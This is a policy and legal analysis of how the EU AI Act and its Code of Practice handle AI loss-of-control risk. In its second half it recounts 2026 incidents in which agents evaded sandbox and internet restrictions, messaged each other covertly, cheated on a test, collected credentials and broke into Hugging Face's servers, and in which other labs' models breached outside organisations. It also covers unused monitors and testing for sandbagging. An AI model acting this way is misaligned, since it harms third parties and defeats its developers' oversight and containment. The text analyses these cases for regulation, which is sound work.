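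All of these powers are for enforcing the AI Act. The Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so the Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking a commitment in the Code.

### The powers

| Power | Article | Condition | Example for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | The Commission needs it to assess compliance | Logs of a company's escape tests |
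| Evaluate a model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Testing whether a model hides its abilities |
| Require safeguards | 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | A monitor that can stop unattended jobs |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93(1)(c) | It is "necessary and appropriate" | Ending sales of a model that resists shutdown |
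| Fine a provider | 101 | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Releasing an advanced agent model without assessing the risk |

A request for information can cover the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Signatories already send the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports, so a request would mainly give it access to the material behind them. For example, the AI Office could ask how many times a company ran a test and why it stopped.

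According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds, to check compliance when a provider's answers are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The second ground is particularly useful for loss of control because the Office does not have to suspect a breach. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

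The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Detailed rules came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS pointed out that, under the draft of those rules, access could extend to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. Access to the weights would matter because evaluators could then retrain the model to check whether it was deliberately underperforming.

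Read literally, the AI Act makes it easier for the European Commission to order a model withdrawn than to order a specific safeguard against loss of control. Under point (a) on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. To order a specific safeguard, the Commission therefore seems to need point (b), which requires a completed evaluation and a serious concern. Ordering a withdrawal has no such precondition.

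The legislators probably didn't intend this, and the Commission would normally have to try a milder measure first. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes withdrawal as a step for "serious cases". The gap also matters less because the Commission can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55. A provider can try to avoid this by offering to add safeguards during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding.

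Even a recall would not reach copies that people have downloaded or one that has escaped.

### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, it could fine Google up to about $12 billion in 2026.

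The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing the AI Office access to a model, or for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if the model is safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

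### What happens if a signatory breaks a commitment?

Suppose Tarnwick, the invented company, has signed the Code but releases a new model without looking for outside evaluators. It has no earlier model that would exempt it, so it has broken a commitment under the Code. But Article 55 of the Act only requires providers to evaluate their models, and does not expressly require outside evaluators. To fine Tarnwick, the Commission would have to show that the company's own evaluation fell short of the Act and that the company was at least negligent.

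The AI Office would have a much easier case if Tarnwick had ignored loss of control altogether. Tarnwick signed the Code, so it would find it hard to argue that it had not known about the risk, and Article 55 itself requires providers to assess systemic risks.

Breaking a commitment also has less direct consequences. When the Code took effect, the Commission promised a lighter burden and more legal certainty to providers who "sign and adhere to" it (EU Reporter, 2025). A signatory that departs from the Code can no longer cite it as proof of compliance on that issue and has to justify its own approach. The Commission can also fine a signatory that falsely claims, in reply to a formal request from the AI Office, to have followed the Code.

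Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. Presumably, a company that tried to keep its commitments would pay a smaller fine than one that signed only for appearances.

### Must a company that did not sign address loss of control?

In most cases a provider must assess the risk of loss of control, although no provision of the Act names it as a risk that every provider has to assess. Article 55 covers "possible systemic risks", which is a low threshold, and a provider can hardly know whether its model poses such a risk without examining it. For example, a company that sells an advanced coding agent would struggle to explain why it had never considered whether people could stop the agent.

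A non-signatory can argue at the outset that loss of control is not a systemic risk of its particular model, and end its analysis there. A signatory with the same model would still have to complete the full assessment. The non-signatory's argument might be reasonable for a model that is poor at using tools and can't work for long without help.

Non-signatories also have more freedom in how they assess the risk. They can adopt a narrower definition, such as the one in the International AI Safety Report, and they have not promised to use outside evaluators or to report self-exfiltration within five days. They still have to satisfy the Commission that their approach is adequate.

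The AI Office may well use the Code to judge even companies that rejected it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, concludes from the first requests for information that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On that view, a company such as Meta, which did not sign, would need some equivalent of the Code's loss-of-control assessment. This is one lawyer's reading, and it is stricter than the Act's wording, since a voluntary code cannot create duties for companies that rejected it.

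The AI Office does not have to accept a company's own list of risks. If a non-signatory left out loss of control, the AI Office could investigate the risk under Article 92, and the Commission could require safeguards if the results were worrying enough. Without the Code, the AI Office has to do more to show that the risk is real.

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Article 111*, third paragraph). This extension covers the three models that the Code's drafters gave as examples in July 2025: o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and more capable models get no extension, so it does little to weaken the rules on loss of control.

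It is less clear how the rules apply when a company keeps updating an old model. Article 111 ends the special treatment of older high-risk AI systems, a separate category, once their design changes significantly, but its paragraph on general-purpose models has no such condition. A company might argue that a heavily updated model is still the one it released in early 2025. The AI Office could reply that so much new training has produced a new model. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models are already covered and to document their reasons.

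The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change this deadline. It also left Articles 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, as the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It did delay the main requirements for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in one area by making it, with some exceptions, the only authority that supervises AI systems like ChatGPT that are built by the same company as the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. Articles 91 to 93 don't give it either power for models.

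Most agents count as systems, so these powers could matter for loss of control, but only indirectly. The duty to assess the risk applies to the model, so an inspection would have to be based on another rule that applies to the agent. The AI Office may use its findings only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those arguably include enforcing Article 55, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### What did the AI Office ask in August 2026?

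On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. A Commission spokesman said they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the companies.

Only some of these companies seem to have received questions about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that certain developers of the "most advanced" models had received them. Others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The group of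 more than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mätzler's account is broadly consistent with this, since he reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen described four subjects of the safety questions:

- how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them
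- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission's questions therefore covered part of loss of control, though apparently without naming it. The question about AI stealing a model covers self-exfiltration, but the Commission asked it as a security question. The questions about evaluators and monitoring are as relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons as to loss of control. None of the public accounts mentions deception, resistance to shutdown or automated AI research. The AI Office may have raised these in the requests themselves, which it does not appear to have published, or in private talks with companies.

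Starting with security makes sense because a company can show who has access to its model's weights and how quickly it would notice a large transfer, whereas there is no agreed test for hidden goals. But if later requests cover only the same subjects, the AI Office will learn much more about whether a model could escape than about whether it would try.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead companies, because the Omnibus's rules on AI systems let a company decline to answer a "simple request". Article 91 always requires a provider to supply what the Commission asks for. Still, Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that had ignored the first.

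The AI Office has also opened channels that may alert it to problems companies don't report. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, meaning firms that build products on someone else's model. Such a firm can complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If a downstream firm's agent kept ignoring commands to stop and the model's provider dismissed this as a glitch, the firm could take the matter to the AI Office.

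### Does it have enough people?

The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 5 to 15 companies have covered models, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has between two and seven people per company. These staff have to deal with all four named risks and any others that arise, and a single company's risk report can run to nearly 200 pages.

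The Commission's own figures are slightly higher. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was also helping. It is unclear whether the lower figure and the Commission's describe the same unit at different times.

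That expertise is better suited to questions about stolen weights than about deceptive models. The AI Office can fill some of the gap with outside experts and with the contractors it sought in 2025 to work on loss of control. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

EU legislators evidently saw a problem too, because the Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources". The requirement is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee extra posts.

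Other critics have focused on the AI Office's passivity. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The AI Office could not yet compel answers at the time of the break-in, which partly excuses its passivity.

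The European Commission has defended a gradual approach. Its "first tool of choice" is informal talks with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It expected to intensify these dialogues after 2 August. There is a good argument for starting with talks when a risk is as hard to measure as loss of control. Engineers may explain a worrying test result more openly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked, and a small team can learn a lot from such meetings.

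Article 101 penalizes misleading answers to formal requests but does not mention misleading answers in a dialogue. The AI Office left some of the most advanced developers out of the August safety questions because it already talked to them regularly, so it gave up that protection with the companies whose models may matter most. It could keep the dialogues and also send those companies a short formal request to confirm the main points in writing, which would take very few staff.

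## Do the rules cover a model that escapes control before release?

The AI Act probably covers an unreleased model if it is a new version of one already on the EU market, but it probably does not directly cover a research model that the company never meant to sell. The European Commission may soon have to decide which unreleased models the Act covers, because in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations while the companies were testing them.

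### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A year earlier, Hugging Face had told the Code's drafters that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

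Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, or IM1. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, played a smaller part. They copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but believed the test would also check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to join in.

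The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the date of the June alert. That date comes from *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
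| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage. It later resumes the tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and widen their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and starts stopping the tests |
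| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Constantin reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said the events did not affect its products or its customers' data.

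OpenAI could have stopped the incident earlier. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning signs. It also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the software on records of the incident, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

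Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If that account is right, Google's model misunderstood its limits, whereas some of OpenAI's agents noted that they were probably exceeding theirs and carried on.

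*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and the AI Office about the July incident. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. His complaint may still be fair, since OpenAI may have told the AI Office only after it told the public.

### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials said that day that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

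Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article. That article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presents the case as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

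On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the scientific panel that the AI Office's first requests had covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. She did not name the companies. For a signatory, this is close to a question about the Code's measures, which list sandboxes as a defence against self-exfiltration.

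According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question goes beyond stolen credentials to whether people can still tell what a model is doing.

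On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

### Was it loss of control or a cyberattack?

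The July incident was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, since the agents broke into another company's servers. It also fits the Code's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. For almost ten weeks, agents used channels that OpenAI had meant to deny them. OpenAI's security staff cleaned up the affected system in early July, but the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

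OpenAI could still shut the models down. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and later locked away IM1's weights. But losing any one of the three abilities in the definition is enough to count as loss of control, and the ability to shut a model down is of little use to a developer that doesn't know it needs to.

Several of the Code's eight sources of loss of control were present. The agents pursued a high score in ways OpenAI did not want, which is misalignment with human intent. Some also collected credentials and access because these might help the group, even when their own tasks did not require them. This resembles power-seeking, although it could equally have been a habit that training had rewarded. OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating in either IM1 or a predecessor.

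The computer scientist Cal Newport disagrees with this kind of reading, arguing that there was no "rogue" agent because OpenAI had built a system to hack and it did so. He thinks the real problem was the company's sloppy containment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the incident as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

Newport is right that containment was poor, as OpenAI's findings on monitoring show, but poor containment does not rule out loss of control. The Code defines loss of control by what people can still do and does not require a model to rebel. The agents' written reasoning also suggests they were not simply following instructions. One noted that the task was to attack a practice target, not Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party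 impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the event mainly as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it.

Even so, OpenAI does not call the July incident a loss of control. It describes the incident as a "warning shot" that today's models make such events possible. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, did use the term. Their open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, referred to "loss-of-control incidents" that had hit European IT systems. The difference is partly one of definition. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and the July incident would not meet it.

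It is less certain that the event amounted to a *systemic* risk. The known damage seems far below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control. But many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an agent that had tampered with them could have spread the harm widely. A company assessing a similar model now would have to consider this possibility.

The label can also affect which safeguards a company chooses. The Code defines cyber offence in terms of enabling attacks, and many safeguards against it are designed to block users' requests for help with hacking. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so such a filter would have had no request to block. Monitoring and better isolation would have helped, and a company is more likely to invest in these if it treats the problem as loss of control.

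### Why the Act might apply before release

Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of a model, as well as from its sale or use. This wording suggests that the duty begins before release, because most development is over by then. Article 52 supports this reading, because the duty to notify the Commission about a model can arise months before release.

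The Code is more explicit, as its recital (a) refers to the entire life of a model, including development before it reaches the market. The Code also counts a signatory's own use of a model as use, and under Measure 4.2 a signatory may "only proceed with the development" of a model if it finds the risks acceptable. By that standard, the June alert should have prompted OpenAI to reconsider whether to continue, and the decision should have gone to the people responsible for systemic risk, not just to the staff on call.

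Another, more practical argument for covering models before release is that Article 55 requires companies to test their models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It would be odd for the Act to require dangerous tests without also covering whether companies run them safely.

After July, OpenAI did much of what Measure 4.2 would have required. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The rule might have changed the timing of OpenAI's response more than its content, but stopping in late June would have prevented the break-in.

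### Why it might not

Three provisions of the AI Act make it hard to apply the rules to a model that escapes control before release. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release more generally. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary from China, argues that the definitions together leave a built-in gap, since the models that escaped were in internal testing.

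The Code cannot close this gap because it cannot extend the Act to more models. If IM1 was not legally a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's commitments under the Code probably did not apply to it either, regardless of what the Code's recitals say about the whole model lifecycle.

Article 2(8) does have an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as something a company does on purpose, to gather data on how a system performs in its intended role. OpenAI was trying to keep its test out of real-world conditions, so the test doesn't fit that description, even once the agents reached another company's servers.

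Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. This is a weaker defence for a commercial laboratory, because the Act's recitals distinguish scientific research from research aimed at a product, and IM1 came out of a programme that exists largely to make products.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper for the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, is the fullest study of the question and sets out both sides. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which has long warned about companies' internal use of advanced AI. The paper describes four routes by which the Act might cover AI that a company uses only internally: the company might put the system into service for its own use in the EU, place it on the market, have staff in the EU who use it, or use its output in the EU.

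However, all four routes were written for AI *systems*, while the duty to assess loss of control applies to *models*. Pistillo proposes reading the provisions together. Under this reading, internal use would bring a model or system under the Act unless its sole purpose was scientific research, but research and testing before then would arguably stay outside the Act.

OpenAI was testing IM1 in July. Unless its staff were already using the model for other work, the incident would fall outside the Act even on this reading, which is designed to cover internal AI. But Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers internally used models from what a provider must do, before release, about models the Act does cover. The answer therefore depends largely on which kind of model escaped.

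This problem is partly due to the Act's age. Gardhouse and colleagues argue in an article on AI agents that the Act tacitly assumes people can draw a boundary around a model at deployment. The OpenAI agents did their damage before any deployment. Some newer American laws are clearer. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

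### The cases in between

Between a product on sale and a laboratory experiment there are several kinds of model, and the law probably treats them differently.

| Model | Does Article 55 apply before release? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A released model that the company is testing internally | Yes | It is already on the market |
| A new version built on the same base as a released model | Probably | The Commission treats it as the same model |
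| A new model that the company plans to sell | Disputed | The duty covers development, but the Act excludes research before release |
| An internal model used to build or run a product | Depends on how essential it is | Recital 97 of the Act |
| A research model that the company never plans to sell | Probably not | It never reaches the market |

**New versions.** According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, when it is first trained on a huge body of text, and any training the provider adds later belongs to the same model. Two versions that behave very differently can therefore be the same model in law. If the first is already on the market, the second does not count as a model before release.

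The OpenAI case could depend on whether IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same pre-training run. If they did, the Commission could argue that IM1 was an unreleased version of a product OpenAI was already selling; otherwise, that argument fails. OpenAI's description of IM1 as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't settle this, but the AI Office can find out by asking OpenAI.

**Models on their way to market.** Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, one of the two models was "not yet released". In August the company wrote that IM1's training runs were for research models that it did not intend to release. Only the first description suggests a future product. The August account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but the difference shows that whether the rules cover a model could depend heavily on a company's own statement of its plans, which it can change.

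Once a model reaches the market, the AI Office can review how it was developed, and the provider must then show that it assessed the risks during that period, including any escape during testing. If an escape leads the company to cancel the release, the AI Office may have no basis for such a review. This makes sense for risks to customers, who will never use the model, but much less sense for loss of control, because the model can still escape again from the company's own computers. A company could keep its most dangerous model in-house for years with fewer duties than it owes on a safer one that it sells.

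Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and companies now use their best models to write code, produce training data and test other models. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model only if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and only if the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines accordingly count internal use that is essential for providing a product or service as placing the model on the market.

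"Essential" is hard to define. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented company from earlier sections, has an internal model called Forge. If Forge grades every answer that Tarn-3 gives in training, Tarnwick could hardly have made Tarn-3 without it, and the exemption seems unlikely to apply. If engineers only occasionally ask Forge to fix a bug, they could manage without it. Most real cases will fall between these two, and will move closer to the first as AI takes over more of the work.

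The AI Office can also scrutinize an unreleased model indirectly, because Article 55 requires a provider to consider the sources of a released model's risks. If Forge had learned to cheat and then graded Tarn-3's answers, it could have passed the habit on to Tarn-3. Tarnwick would therefore have to examine Forge to assess Tarn-3, even if Forge were exempt. This requirement would cover flaws that spread into products, but not an escape by Forge itself.

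### Was a report due?

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the July incident under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Constantin was more doubtful in August, suggesting that the reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work.

The rules apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to IM1. Fortune described only one of the two models as unreleased, so Sol was apparently already on the market, and OpenAI therefore had to report any serious incident that involved it. But IM1, the unreleased model, caused the worst of the damage. If Sol had not taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it did not have to report anything to the AI Office.

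To meet the Act's definition, the incident must also have led to a listed harm. As quoted by DLA Piper, the definition includes incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to one, so it would not matter that the agents acted through stolen accounts. It is less clear which harm applies. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. Copying its code and taking over its servers might be serious harm to property, though the owner kept the originals. The agents also obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data". If this included personal data about people in the EU, the breach of data protection law could be enough by itself.

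The answer is simpler under the Code, at least on the broader reading of Measure 9.3, which makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable in itself. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

The report could have been due earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team was already dealing with agents that had broken into the company's own software. If that was a serious breach and the team suspected the models, the deadline was 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the agents were doing, which may justify a later deadline. But a deadline that starts with awareness has a weakness, because it gives more time to companies that understand their models poorly.

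OpenAI's handling of other incidents gives little guidance. Its agents took over the German wiki in the spring, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report on it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay". Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. In the RubyGems case, Euractiv found that the AI Office was already in contact with OpenAI although the company had filed no formal report, so informal contact apparently does not count as one.

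### How the Commission could bring a case

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have argued publicly that the Act does not apply. Both answered the Commission's requests but did not immediately reply when Bloomberg asked about the planned investigations. They may well raise the research exclusion if the Commission opens formal proceedings, since legal experts already raised it in October.

The Commission has not set out its legal position, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach is promising because the Commission would not have to treat the escape itself as the offence. It could start with a model on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk that the model would break out of a test. OpenAI's own findings would help the Commission's case.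 OpenAI ran the tests without protections that it gives its customers. When it later put a model behind the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI might reply that it had to remove safeguards to learn what its models could do. That is true, but it still had to contain the models during the tests.

If the Claude model was on the market when it attacked the three organisations, the exclusion for testing before release would not help Anthropic much.

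The main break-in took place in July 2026, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it, so OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct in that period. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failing continued after 2 August, for example that a company was still selling a model without having adequately assessed the risk of loss of control.

A formal case would be slow, and a court might side with the companies on unreleased models. The Commission could get some of the benefit sooner by revising its guidelines to explain when an internal model counts as essential to a product, and when a research model counts as a version of one already on sale. Guidelines would not bind the courts, but companies would know which internal models the AI Office expected them to assess and could no longer plausibly claim ignorance.
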